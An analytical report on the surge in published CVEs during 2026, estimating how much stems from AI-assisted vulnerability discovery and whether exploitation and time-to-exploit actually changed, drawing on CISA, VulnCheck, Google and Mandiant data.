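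VulnCheck notes that CNAs fill in the credits field inconsistently. A vendor that finds a flaw in its own product has little reason to name the tool. Microsoft, for instance, unveiled MDASH, its own AI system for finding flaws, in May. According to CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026), Microsoft's July update addressed 622 vulnerabilities, three times the previous record of 206, set in June. Microsoft is not required to say which of them MDASH found.

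Embargoes also keep some AI discoveries out of the public counts. Anthropic's policy is to wait 90 days before publishing a finding and 45 days after a patch, with extensions. A flaw that Claude found in May might not have been publicly credited until August or later, so the lists that Garrity merged in July mostly reflect discoveries from before Mythos Preview was widely in use. Anthropic did not always keep to this timetable. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported ten findings that were still undisclosed in June, past the 90-day mark. Anthropic then left the ledger unchanged until around the end of August, when it added the missing entries, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

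The delay was still large in November. Anthropic's dashboard identified about 95 of its 230 CVEs. The rest were for findings still under embargo or records the CNA had not yet published. Some of those may already have been in the monthly totals without being linked to Claude.

Other flaws found by AI never get a CVE. Anthropic lets the maintainer decide whether to publish an advisory, and some maintainers release the fix without one. Others publish only a GitHub advisory. If GitHub later assigns that advisory a CVE number, the CVE will look like backfilling, even though a model found the flaw in 2026.

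The errors in the other direction are smaller. Four of the findings on Anthropic's dashboard each appear under two CVE numbers, so a count of CVEs counts them twice. Models also find the same bug repeatedly. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's total of reported findings was lower in November than in October because many of them turned out to be duplicates of one another.

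False reports are common, but most of them probably fail before they become CVEs. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, participants described fabricated evidence, references to functions that did not exist, and long, polished reports of things that were not flaws. Several noted that the obviously worthless submissions were disappearing and that wrong reports now looked professional, so rejecting them takes more work. A few will still become CVEs. It would take hundreds of false or duplicate entries to change the 3 per cent figure noticeably, whereas a single large vendor could double it by deciding to label its AI-found flaws.

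### How much of the 2026 rise could be due to AI

The 1,061 CVEs credited to AI give a lower limit on its contribution. If none of them would have been recorded without AI, they account for 9 per cent of the rise in CVEs between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The lists of credited CVEs end before the steepest growth, so there is no equivalent figure for the autumn.

The number of CVEs beyond what the earlier growth of about 25 per cent a year would have produced is an upper limit on how many can be credited to AI. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* fitted a statistical model to the monthly counts since 2017 and found that growth had sped up in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. Generative AI did not start that trend, and it is reasonable to assume that the trend would have continued without AI.

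Backfilling also has to be subtracted. The most generous allowance is to count all the extra CVEs from GitHub and VulnCheck as backfilling and assume they continue at their January-to-April rate.

| | January to June | January to November |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs published in 2026 | 34,903 | 106,057 |
| CVEs published in the same months of 2025 | 23,590 | 42,369 |
| Expected for 2026 at 25% growth | 29,500 | 53,000 |
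| Excess over the trend | 5,400 | 53,100 |
| Most generous allowance for backfilling | 6,500 | 11,900 |
| Excess after that allowance | none | 41,200 |

The first-half figures, also calculated from Epoch AI's monthly counts, do not settle whether AI increased the total, and either view was defensible in June. If backfilling was as large as the allowance, no excess is left, and AI need not have added any CVEs. The CVEs credited to AI are consistent with this, because they could have replaced flaws that people would otherwise have found by hand. If there was no backfilling, AI could account for up to 5,400 CVEs, almost half of the rise.

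Data from the summer and autumn removed most of that ambiguity. Over eleven months the excess comes to between 41,200 and 53,100 CVEs, or 65 to 83 per cent of the year's total increase of 63,700. The choice of trend makes little difference. Before adjusting for backfilling, the excess would be 55,200 if the total had grown by 20 per cent, as in 2025, and 46,700 if it had grown by 40 per cent, as in 2024.

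The gap between the credited CVEs and this ceiling has several causes besides uncredited discovery by AI. The largest of these is probably extra searching by people, though there is no count of the hours they spent. Changes in how vendors report vulnerabilities, such as Oracle's, also account for some of the gap.

A smaller part consists of flaws in AI products themselves. Google's threat analysts tracked more than 1,500 of these in 2026, including 782 in frameworks for running AI agents, according to *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026). That is under 3 per cent of the CVEs published from January to August. AI is responsible for these flaws because the products would not exist without it, regardless of how people find the flaws.

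Vulnerabilities introduced by AI-written code are harder to count. Vibe Security Radar, a public tracker, starts from the change that fixed a flaw, traces it back to the change that introduced it, and looks there for the signature of an AI coding tool. A language model then checks whether the AI-written code caused the problem. The method misses code copied from a chatbot without a signature, and the tracker's coverage ends in March 2026, so it provides little evidence about the summer. AI-written code is unlikely to explain the jump at the large vendors, though. Mozilla described the Firefox flaws as "latent", meaning they were already in the code, and much of what Anthropic reported was in old, established projects.

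Empirical Security found that only 24 of the 100 most prolific CNAs had measurably sped up their publication, and that VulnCheck had been accelerating ever since it started. These findings are a reason for caution about any single explanation. If AI had made flaws easier to find everywhere, one might expect more CNAs to have sped up. But people have to validate each flaw and write the record before a CVE appears, so a CNA with no spare staff will publish at its old rate however many reports it receives. The analysis also predates the largest monthly totals.

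AI's share is probably much nearer the upper bound than the lower bound. The monthly total quadrupled in a year, and the number of people skilled enough to find serious flaws cannot have grown that fast. Human effort could explain a good part of the excess, but much of that effort exists because the models made searching worthwhile. An engineer who spends June checking Claude's suggestions would probably not have spent it reading the same code unaided. AI plausibly accounts for more than half of the 2026 rise if this induced effort counts as an effect of AI. The share is smaller if it includes only flaws that people could not have found without a model, and there is no good way to measure it.

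### Whether AI-found flaws are more dangerous

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that half of the flaws it classed as probably AI-discovered could lead to remote code execution, compared with 26 per cent of other CVEs. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on someone else's machine over a network, and is among the worst things a flaw can allow.

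Google's own risk ratings, which are separate from CVSS scores, show a less alarming difference:

| Google's rating, January to August 2026 | Probably AI-discovered | Other flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Remainder (high risk or worse) | about 3% | about 3% |

The first two rows come from Mascellino, and the third is the remainder. AI-found flaws are much less often trivial, but they are no more likely to reach the top of the scale. A Google analyst told Greig (2026), in *Google*, that the company calls a flaw high-risk if exploiting it would do notable, direct damage with no major obstacle. The number of high-risk flaws rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, but their share of all disclosures barely changed and was still only 3 per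 cent in August.

Google attributes much of the difference to researchers aiming their AI agents at critical infrastructure instead of scanning software at random. A human team with the same targets would also find more serious flaws. The type of bug also matters. About 70 per cent of the CVEs listed on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data outside the space set aside for it. These errors are typical of older code in languages such as C, and attackers can use some of them for remote code execution. The comparison group includes thousands of flaws in WordPress plugins, where such errors are rare.

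Severity scores are less reliable here than Google's ratings. Erick Galinkin of the chipmaker NVIDIA told the CVE Program's forum that models tend to overstate severity when simply asked for a score, and do better when they assess each part of the CVSS formula separately. If CNAs copy inflated scores into their records, some of the growth in high and critical CVEs in 2026 is an artefact of how people write reports.

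Exploitation by attackers is a better test of how dangerous these flaws are. Of the 1,061 CVEs credited to AI, VulnCheck found evidence that 14 (1.3 per cent) had been exploited, including flaws in Windows, the Linux kernel, ActiveMQ and remote-access software from BeyondTrust. VulnCheck put the rate for all vulnerabilities at 1.4 per cent and concluded that AI-found flaws were not inherently more likely to be exploited.

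Fourteen cases are too few for a firm conclusion. If the credited CVEs were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate would be about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Within that range, AI-found flaws could be half as dangerous as VulnCheck's average or one and a half times as dangerous.

The 1.4 per cent is also the wrong benchmark for the CVEs credited to AI. VulnCheck divided the 495 flaws that it newly listed as exploited in the first half of 2026 by the number of CVEs published in that half-year. But attackers were first seen using 148 of the 495 more than a year after publication, so those 148 cannot be among the CVEs published in that half-year. Nearly all the CVEs credited to AI are recent, so the fair comparison is with other recent flaws.

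| Group | Exploited | CVEs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-credited CVEs | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| Newly exploited flaws of any age | 495 | 34,903 | 1.4% |
| Exploited within a year of publication | 347 | 34,903 | 1.0% |
| Exploited within 31 days of publication | about 200 | 34,903 | 0.6% |

The right rate for comparison lies between the last two rows. The 31-day figure is too low because attackers had up to six months to exploit a flaw published in January, and the one-year figure is too high because it includes flaws published in 2025. At these rates, between 6 and 10 of the 1,061 AI-credited flaws would have been exploited, but VulnCheck found 14. AI-credited flaws may therefore be up to about twice as likely to be exploited as other recent ones, although comparing 1.3 with 1.4 per cent makes them look slightly less likely.

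The gap could easily have causes other than AI. The credited lists favour well-known software, which attackers prefer to target regardless of who finds its flaws. Researchers may also be keener to explain how they found a flaw once attackers have started to use it, which would add exploited flaws to the lists. With 14 cases, the result is also well within what chance could produce if the true rate were 1 per cent.

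On the other hand, Glasswing and its counterparts at Microsoft and OpenAI started only in April and May, so attackers had a few weeks at most to exploit much of what these programmes found. Working exploits can appear quickly. Securin's *Don't Judge an AI-Discovered CVE by Its Category* counted 37 separate public exploits for a flaw in the web server nginx little more than a week after its disclosure. Public exploit code makes attacks much easier, whether or not anyone has used it yet.

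Some of the most serious discoveries came after VulnCheck's cut-off. On 19 August the security company Wiz used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help find a flaw in PHP, the language that runs much of the web. A day later it confirmed that an attacker without a login could run code on sites built with Drupal, a popular publishing system. According to Willison's blog (2026), a leak and a video that another security firm published by mistake sped up the development of exploit code, which was circulating widely by 21 October.

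## How many vulnerabilities are exploited

CNAs published two and a half times as many CVEs in the first eleven months of 2026 as in the same months of 2025. The lists of exploited vulnerabilities also grew, but far more slowly and each by a different amount.

heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025* gives the additions to CISA's catalogue for 2023 to 2025. The 2026 figure comes from *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), in which KBY Technologies, a technology company, made its own count of the entries. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives VulnCheck's total for 2025. Google's threat analysts count all the exploited flaws they know of. They also keep an older count of zero-days, which *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) extended to the end of 2025.

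| Count | Before 2025 | 2025 | 2026 | Change in pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA KEV, flaws added | 187 in 2023, 185 in 2024 | 245 | 324 to 27 November | +45% |
| VulnCheck KEV, flaws added | about 380 in the second half of 2023 | 884 | 495 to the end of June | +12% |
| Google, all exploited flaws | series starts in 2025 | 127 | 141 to the end of August | +67% |
| Google, zero-days only | 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 | 90 | about 88 to the end of August | about +45% |

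The last column compares monthly averages, except in the CISA row, which compares additions over the same dates in both years (324 against 224). The 88 zero-days are Google's average of 11 a month multiplied by eight. VulnCheck's 2023 figure is an estimate from its ratio of exploited to published flaws.

### Checking CISA's figures

CISA publishes its catalogue as a file that anyone can count, and separate tallies agree. The catalogue held 1,484 flaws in December 2025, according to *CISA KEV Catalog Expands* by UZCERT, Uzbekistan's computer emergency response team. *Known Exploited Vulnerability Catalogs*, a live comparison by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident-response centre, showed 1,713 on 17 September 2026, 229 more. KBY Technologies counted 203 additions up to the end of August, which leaves 26 for the first 17 days of September. That is plausible for a month with 43 additions in all.

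The comparison cannot start in 2022 because CISA was then still adding flaws that attackers had exploited years before. The agency launched the catalogue in November 2021 with 311 flaws, and subtracting later additions from the current total gives about 870 by the end of 2022. The yearly additions become meaningful in 2023. They stayed flat in 2023 and 2024, then rose by 32 per cent in 2025. The 45 per cent growth in 2026 is therefore a moderate acceleration of a rise that began before the strongest models came out.

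The timing within 2026 is more telling. KBY Technologies' monthly counts, grouped by quarter, can be set against Epoch AI's counts of published CVEs:

| Period | Added to CISA KEV, 2025 | Added to CISA KEV, 2026 | Change | Change in CVEs published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 73 | 71 | −3% | +23% |
| April to June | 59 | 75 | +27% | +74% |
| July to September | 51 | 100 | +96% | +220% |
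| October to November | 41 | 78 | +90% | +372% |

The KEV figures in the last row stop at 27 November in both years. CISA added 172 flaws from January to July 2026, 20 more than in the same months of 2025, a difference that chance alone could produce. From August to 27 November it added 152, compared with 72 a year earlier, and chance cannot plausibly explain that difference. Part of the increase arose because CISA listed flaws more slowly in autumn 2025 than it had that spring. But the daily rate of additions from August to 27 November 2026 was also 57 per cent higher than in the first seven months of that year.

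### Why the lists grew at different rates

Most of the gap between VulnCheck's 12 per cent and CISA's 45 per cent arises because VulnCheck's count stops in June. By KBY Technologies' count, CISA's list was 11 per cent ahead of the previous year at that point, so the two lists showed similar growth over the months that both cover. Cisco Talos (2026) put CISA's growth to mid-year at 13 per cent and concluded that the real-world impact had not caught up with the surge in discoveries. Three months later, *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) put the growth at 37 per cent.

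The rules for adding a vulnerability affect the size of the lists of exploited vulnerabilities more than their growth. CISA calls its *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* the authoritative source of vulnerabilities exploited in the wild, but VulnCheck listed 3.6 times as many in 2025 under its wider rules. Nearly all the difference comes from VulnCheck's broader coverage. Its additions covered 518 vendors, while CISA's covered 99, mostly makers of products that US federal agencies use.

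Google's count is the smallest because it includes only flaws that became public and were attacked within the period. Its monthly average also rose fastest, by 67 per cent up to August, while CISA's list was up 22 per cent. The exact percentage for Google is uncertain because the counts are small, at 127 flaws in 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports that exploited flaws with Google's "high risk" rating rose from 28 to 75 between the two periods. The remaining lower-rated flaws, 99 in 2025 and 66 in 2026, averaged 8.25 a month in both years, so all of the growth in the monthly average was in flaws that are easy to exploit and do direct damage. Analysts may raise a flaw's rating after seeing it attacked, which would exaggerate this pattern, but this could have created the pattern only if the practice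 changed between the two years.

Google attributes most of the increase to n-days. Mascellino reports a monthly average of 10.5 exploited flaws in 2025 and 18 in 2026, of which 8 and 11 were zero-days. N-days therefore rose from 2.5 to 7 a month, accounting for 60 per cent of the increase. Replacing the rounded 2025 average with the yearly total of 90 zero-days from Charrier and colleagues lowers that share to about half. At best, n-days account for a slim majority of the increase, so zero-days deserve attention too.

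Zero-days had stayed between 60 and 100 a year. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues took that range as a sign of stabilisation. At the average monthly rate for January to August 2026, the full year would have about 130. August had 22, but leaving it out still gives a yearly pace of about 110, which is above the 2023 record. That margin is small enough that a low count in the autumn could eliminate it.

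### The falling ratio of exploited to published flaws

VulnCheck's ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws peaked at 2.7 per cent in the second half of 2023 and fell to 1.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. People have cited such falls as evidence that AI-found flaws are harmless or that defenders are winning.

The ratio fell only because the number of published CVEs grew faster than the number exploited. CNAs published about 14,000 CVEs per half-year in 2023, and the ratio of 2.7 per cent implies about 380 exploited flaws. In the first half of 2026 there were 495 exploited flaws and 34,903 published ones. The number exploited had risen by about 30 per cent and the number published by almost 150 per cent. If CNAs had still been publishing 14,000 per half-year, the ratio would have risen to 3.5 per cent.

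Much of the growth in published CVEs came from entries such as Linux bug fixes and backfilled advisories, which were never likely to interest attackers. The falling share of CVEs that are exploited is therefore not evidence that attacks are becoming rarer. However, a randomly chosen new CVE is less likely to matter to a defender than it was in 2023.

The ratio varies by source. Google's equivalent figure is 0.23 per cent, or one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. KBY Technologies found 231 additions to CISA's catalogue with a 2026 identifier, which is 0.22 per cent of the CVEs published up to November. VulnCheck's figure is six times higher because its list covers more vendors and includes old flaws that attackers have only recently started exploiting.

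Exploit prediction scores also suggest that few severe vulnerabilities will be exploited. Cisco Talos found about 3,700 CVEs with a CVSS score of 9 or more by the middle of 2026, and 95 per cent of them had an EPSS probability below 5 per cent. Only 32 had a probability of 50 per cent or more, and CISA had already listed 25 of those as exploited. But EPSS is trained on past attacks, so its scores would be slow to reflect a change in what attackers can do.

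### Microsoft's advisories

Microsoft is the clearest single case. It releases fixes on a fixed day each month, has assigned identifiers to its own flaws for years, and often discloses known exploitation when it releases the fix. Changes in who reports flaws or assigns identifiers therefore affect its figures less than they affect the world total.

Microsoft published an average of about 100 advisories a month before June 2026, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026). The September release had 975, and attackers had exploited three of those flaws. The October release had 1,415. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 85 of the October flaws were critical and attackers had exploited one.

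CISA's catalogue covers a longer period and shows the same thing. It gained 38 Microsoft flaws between January and 27 November 2025, about 3.5 for every 100 advisories, and 41 in the same months of 2026. Microsoft's 2026 releases contained at least 3,700 flaws by October, not counting August's, so the 2025 rate would have produced around 130 additions.

These figures tend to undercount exploitation. Talos reported the October count on the day of the release, so it includes only flaws that attackers had exploited before Microsoft fixed them. It leaves out any later attacks developed by studying the patches, and six weeks is also a short time for the September count to capture them. But by late November the catalogue would have picked up attacks on the June and July flaws, and the total for Microsoft hardly changed.

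Dontje attributes this to the models working through decades of old code in widely used products. Attackers do not need most of the flaws the models find. As Hinton summarises the argument, a criminal group needs only enough working flaws to reach its targets, and it can use the same ones against many organisations. On this view, the number of exploited flaws depends much more on how many attackers there are and what they want than on how many flaws are available. If that is right, even a tenfold increase in available flaws would leave the number exploited nearly unchanged, as it did for Microsoft.

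Among other vendors, too, those with the largest increases in published flaws were not, on the whole, those with the largest increases in exploited flaws. Oracle's July release alone fixed more than 1,200 CVEs, yet Oracle is not among the ten vendors with the most additions to CISA's catalogue in 2026, the tenth of which has five. Google's additions rose from 6 to 10, while its count of published Chrome flaws soared, and Linux's additions rose from 7 to 9. Cisco had the largest increase, from 7 to 22. It makes the firewalls and network controllers that attackers have long favoured as a way in, and five of its 22 additions are in one product for managing corporate networks. By Talos's count, the share of CISA's additions that affect networking equipment rose from 20 per cent in the first quarter to 27 per cent by the end of September.

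### What else could have moved the counts

CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities began to grow faster shortly after the agency introduced a nomination form and a new patching directive. The form could have brought in extra evidence. The directive ties deadlines to risk, so each entry may now require less of federal agencies, which could make CISA more willing to list minor flaws. The additions covered 123 vendors, up from 92 a year earlier, and either attackers targeting more products or new people sending in nominations could explain that increase.

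Google's count is the best check on this, because a CISA form does not determine what Google's analysts record. That count had already risen by two thirds before CISA's busiest months. The check is imperfect because Google also uses public reports, including CISA listings. CIRCL compared five catalogues, not including VulnCheck's, and found that 2,629 of 2,968 flaws appear in more than one. The catalogues list 44 per cent of those shared flaws on the same day, often because one copies another's date. For 56 per cent of the flaws, the only evidence is reports, with no first-hand observation from a decoy or an investigation, so three lists that agree may all rely on one company's blog post.

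Staffing could also affect CISA's figures, because people have to check the evidence for each entry. A staff shortage would lower the count, so it might have made the 2026 increase look smaller but cannot have caused it. KBY Technologies argues that the sign to watch for is a sharp slowdown in additions with no matching fall in attacks.

VulnCheck's list is more sensitive to new reporters. In 2025, 118 organisations were the first to report an attack on some flaw. One of the biggest increases came from CrowdSec, a company that pools attack data from its users, which VulnCheck had only just added as a source. Another came from VulnCheck's own "canaries", real vulnerable machines that it puts online to see who attacks them. In the first half of 2026, Patchstack was the first to report 70 of the 495 flaws, CrowdSec 64 and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs decoys around the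 world, 57. The half-year total rose by only about 45 flaws from one half to the next, so a modest change in what any one of these three looks for could account for the whole rise.

VulnCheck's own canary machines detected attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had only 12 of those 61 on its list. The count includes only flaws with CVE identifiers, and VulnCheck itself issued the identifiers for 34 of the 495.

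WordPress plugins have a similar effect. VulnCheck links the increase in exploited CVEs since 2024 to companies that began assigning CVE numbers to plugin flaws on a large scale around then. Attackers had been breaking into websites through plugins long before that, but attacks on flaws without a number were not counted as exploited CVEs. This explanation works less well for 2026. Patchstack published far fewer plugin CVEs in the first four months of 2026 than a year earlier, yet content management systems, the category WordPress dominates, grew to a third of VulnCheck's list. Australia's signals intelligence agency warned in July of a large campaign against such systems, so some of that growth probably reflects a real increase in attacks.

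A small number of exploited flaws are in products built around AI. VulnCheck counted 28 in the first half of 2026, about 6 per cent of its list, in software such as Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. Google's analysts had confirmed exploitation of only a handful. Neither count measures attackers' own use of AI.

Finally, some attacks are discovered late. CISA listed the median flaw in its catalogue 251 days after the CVE was published. That figure overstates the current delay because it includes old flaws CISA added when the catalogue was new, but recent flaws will certainly keep being added to the lists for years.

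KBY Technologies infers from the age of the entries that attackers are turning to newer flaws. Only 13 per cent of the 2026 additions have an identifier from 2023 or earlier, against 22 per cent of the 2025 additions. But a 2023 identifier was two years old in 2025 and three years old in 2026, so the 2026 share would be smaller even if attackers had not changed their habits.

### Flaws, attacks and victims

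Each catalogue counts a flaw once, however many people it harms. Google saw six separate groups exploit one flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software within a week of its disclosure, which adds only one entry. In July attackers tried to take over huge numbers of sites by combining two WordPress flaws, a method known as WP2Shell, which adds two entries. Charrier and colleagues note that several attacks on mobile phones in 2025 needed a chain of three or more flaws, which raised the zero-day count. As phones become harder to attack, each successful attack may add more zero-days to the total, even if the number of victims falls.

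Exploitation could become much worse without any list of exploited vulnerabilities growing, if attackers used the same flaws faster or against more organisations. AI that automates attacks would have that effect. A list could also grow while harm stayed level. CISA's data on ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation's files for payment, suggest something like this in 2026. CISA marked 28 of the 324 additions to its list as known to be used in ransomware campaigns, compared with 29 of 224 a year earlier. Garrity points out that investigators often link a flaw to ransomware long after the first attack, so the 2026 number will rise.

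The share of break-ins that start with an exploited flaw is closer to what matters to victims. Verizon, the US telecoms company, and Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, each publish an annual figure. The 2026 editions describe cases from before that spring, so they can serve as a baseline but cannot show an effect of the models released in April and May. The share can fall even when criminals exploit as many flaws as before, if they make more use of phishing or stolen passwords.

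Old flaws remain useful to attackers in large part because organisations are slow to patch them. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of the CISA-listed flaws detected on their systems, and that fixing them was taking longer than before. If nearly three quarters of these flaws remain at least partly open, an attacker with a working exploit from last year has little reason to develop a new one.

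By the end of June 2026, 46 per cent of the flaws CISA had added to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities that year had identifiers from 2025 or earlier. By the end of September, the share was a third. It falls during any year as new flaws accumulate, so the decline is not a sign of progress. The oldest flaws added in 2026 date from 2008.

More patches could make this worse even if none of the new flaws is ever exploited. A company that can test and install 100 Microsoft fixes a month now has to choose among more than a thousand, and may postpone the fix for a flaw that attackers are using. Published figures do not yet separate this effect from ordinary neglect.

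### Has exploitation barely moved, or is it rising late?

The argument that exploitation has barely changed relies mainly on evidence from Microsoft and on VulnCheck's count of early attacks. VulnCheck counted the flaws published in each half-year that attackers used within 31 days of publication. The count for the first half of the year was 196 in 2024, 194 in 2025 and about 200 in 2026. This comparison is fairer than most because attackers have had nearly the same time to use every flaw. Almost 50 per cent more flaws were published in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier, but attackers used about the same number. In July VulnCheck called the impact of AI-assisted discovery "real but modest".

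The case for a delayed rise in exploitation is based on later data. VulnCheck's data end in June, before CNAs published two thirds of the year's CVEs and before CISA's monthly additions jumped. By August, Google's count of exploited high-risk flaws had already reached nearly three times its total for all of 2025. Attackers also need time to obtain a model, learn to use it and build it into their work, and defenders need time to notice. Greig reports that Google's analysts say only that "it is possible" attackers are using AI to turn patches into exploits.

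On the evidence to November, more flaws are under attack than a year ago. CISA's and Google's counts both rose by more than chance would explain, and changes in reporting are unlikely to explain all of the increase. The increase is not concentrated at Microsoft and Oracle, as it would be if the cause were simply that AI finds thousands of flaws and attackers then exploit them. If AI contributed, it was probably by helping attackers target the kinds of product they already preferred, such as network equipment and websites. But these lists would look much the same after an ordinary busy period for criminals and spies who target that equipment.

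VulnCheck's next half-yearly count should help show whether the growth in published CVEs is leading to more exploitation. In 2025 attackers exploited about 0.8 per cent of new CVEs within 31 days. CNAs published 71,154 CVEs from July to November 2026, and at the same rate attackers would exploit about 570 of them that quickly. A count near 200 would mean that attackers are still ignoring almost all of the extra flaws. A count of 300 or 400 would mean that the extra flaws, or better tools for exploiting them, have begun to increase exploitation.

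CISA's additions in the first half of 2027 will help test whether attackers are working through the flaws of 2026 with a delay. If they are, many of those additions should carry 2026 identifiers and come from the vendors whose published totals rose most. If Microsoft's and Oracle's flaws from summer 2026 are still largely absent by then, lag will no longer be a good explanation.

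## How quickly flaws are exploited

The best-known figures on time-to-exploit, the delay between a patch's release and the first known attack on the flaw, come from Mandiant. Its average was 63 days in 2018, minus 1 day in 2024 and an estimated minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The 2025 estimate means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out.

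VulnCheck's figures are mixed. Its median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, which suggests that attackers are getting faster, but the share of exploited flaws that they had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29.0 to 23.4 per cent, which suggests the opposite. The security company Rapid7 reported that 71 per cent of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

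The three companies measure different things:

| | Mandiant | VulnCheck | Rapid7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts | Release of the patch | Publication of the CVE | Public disclosure |
| Type of average | Mean | Median | Mean, and share within a week |
| Zero-days | Included, as negative delays | Included | Unclear |
| Flaws that qualify | Exploited flaws disclosed in the period (in recent editions) | Flaws of any age that attackers were first seen using in the period | Newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity |
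| Number of flaws | 138 for 2023, 112 for 2024 | 884 for 2025, 495 for early 2026 | 43 |

Mandiant takes the flaws disclosed in a period and measures how long attackers took to exploit them, while VulnCheck takes the flaws first exploited in a period and measures how old they were. Mandiant's method makes exploitation in recent years look too fast, because the slower attacks on flaws disclosed in those years have not happened yet. VulnCheck's result depends on how many new and old flaws there are to attack.

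### Attacks that have not happened yet

Suppose attackers eventually exploit 100 of the flaws that CNAs publish in any given month. They exploit 40 within a month of publication, 20 over the next five months and 40 after that. An analyst who looks back after many years sees all 100, with a median delay of about three and a half months. An analyst who looks after only six months sees 60, with a median delay of about three weeks. The share exploited within a month therefore appears to rise from 40 per cent for older flaws to 67 per cent for newer ones, even though attackers behaved the same way.

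This is right-censoring, and it affects Mandiant's newest figures most. Google community manager matthewnichols (2024) announced the 2023 edition in October 2024 in *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends*, so attackers had had about ten months to exploit a flaw from December 2023. The estimate for 2025 appeared in a chart in xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), a blog post from 17 May 2026, so attackers had had at most five months to exploit a flaw from December 2025.

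A few late attacks can raise the mean considerably. If the mean of minus 7 days was calculated from the 127 exploited flaws that Google counted for 2025, and attackers later exploit ten more of that year's flaws, each 300 days after its patch, the mean rises to about plus 15 days.

VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication, which has stayed near 200 per half-year, largely avoids this bias.

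### Mandiant's sample and its average

Mandiant also changed which flaws it counts. *Think Fast* (Metrick, Semrau and Sadayappan, 2020) analysed 60 flaws that attackers had exploited, or that had received a CVE number, between January 2018 and September 2019. The sample included one flaw from 2010 and another from 2012, because the first known attacks on them came in 2019. By the 2021–22 edition, summarised in SoS-VO's *Time-To-Exploit*, the sample consisted of 246 flaws that had become public in those two years, so older flaws no longer qualified. *Threat Actors Are Exploiting Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (Pernet) describes the 2023 sample in the same way.

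In a sample of 60, a single flaw with a delay of nine years, or about 3,300 days, adds 55 days to the mean. The flaws from 2010 and 2012 together would add more than 90 days, so Mandiant probably left out at least one of them when it calculated the 63-day mean. If it kept the other, the change of rule explains much of the later fall.

The summaries also differ on the starting point. Pernet counts from the release of the patch, while SoS-VO's summary of the earlier edition counts from public disclosure. This may only be loose wording, but it could matter, because disclosure came about nine days before the patch on average in Metrick and colleagues' sample, and the whole fall in time to exploitation from 2023 to 2024 was six days.

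The series looks like this, with the early averages and the later zero-day shares from Pernet and the 2024 sample size from Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation*:

| Flaws from | Mean delay | Flaws in the sample | Share that were zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 63 days | 60 | 58% |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days | – | – |
| 2021–22 | 32 days | 246 | 62% |
| 2023 | 5 days | 138 | 70% |
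| 2024 | −1 day | 112 | – |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days | – | – |

Even in 2018–19, when the mean time to exploitation was 63 days, most of the exploited flaws were zero-days, meaning that attackers used them before a patch came out. The typical exploited flaw was therefore already under attack before its patch, well before the mean approached zero.

There is also no sign that attackers became quicker in the first weeks after a patch. Metrick and colleagues' percentages imply that attackers exploited 29 per cent of the 2018–19 n-days within a week of the patch and about 64 per cent within a month. For 2023 the shares were 29 and 56 per cent. The samples are small, at about 25 and 41 n-days.

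Late attacks became less common in 2023. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that in earlier years at least a quarter of exploited flaws were first attacked after more than six months. In 2023, only two n-days were first attacked that late.

The steepest drop, from 32 days to 5, combines this change with the growing share of zero-days. The mean is the zero-days' share times their average delay, plus the n-days' share times theirs. Suppose that attackers used zero-days 10 days before the patch on average, and n-days 100 days after it. The mix of 2021–22 then gives Mandiant's figure almost exactly:

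0.62 × (−10) + 0.38 × 100 = 31.8 days

With the 2023 mix and the same two averages, the mean falls to 23 days:

0.70 × (−10) + 0.30 × 100 = 23 days

To reach 5 days, the average for n-days would also have to fall from 100 to 40. The 10 and the 100 are invented, but the result does not depend much on them. If the average for zero-days stayed constant anywhere between 0 and minus 30 days, the growing share of zero-days accounts for between a quarter and a half of the drop. A decline in late n-day attacks accounts for the rest, though some of those attacks may not have happened yet when Mandiant did its count.

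### How a few flaws pull the mean below zero

If attackers exploit nine flaws 12 days after the patch and a tenth 182 days before it, the median delay is 12 days and the mean is minus 7.4 days.

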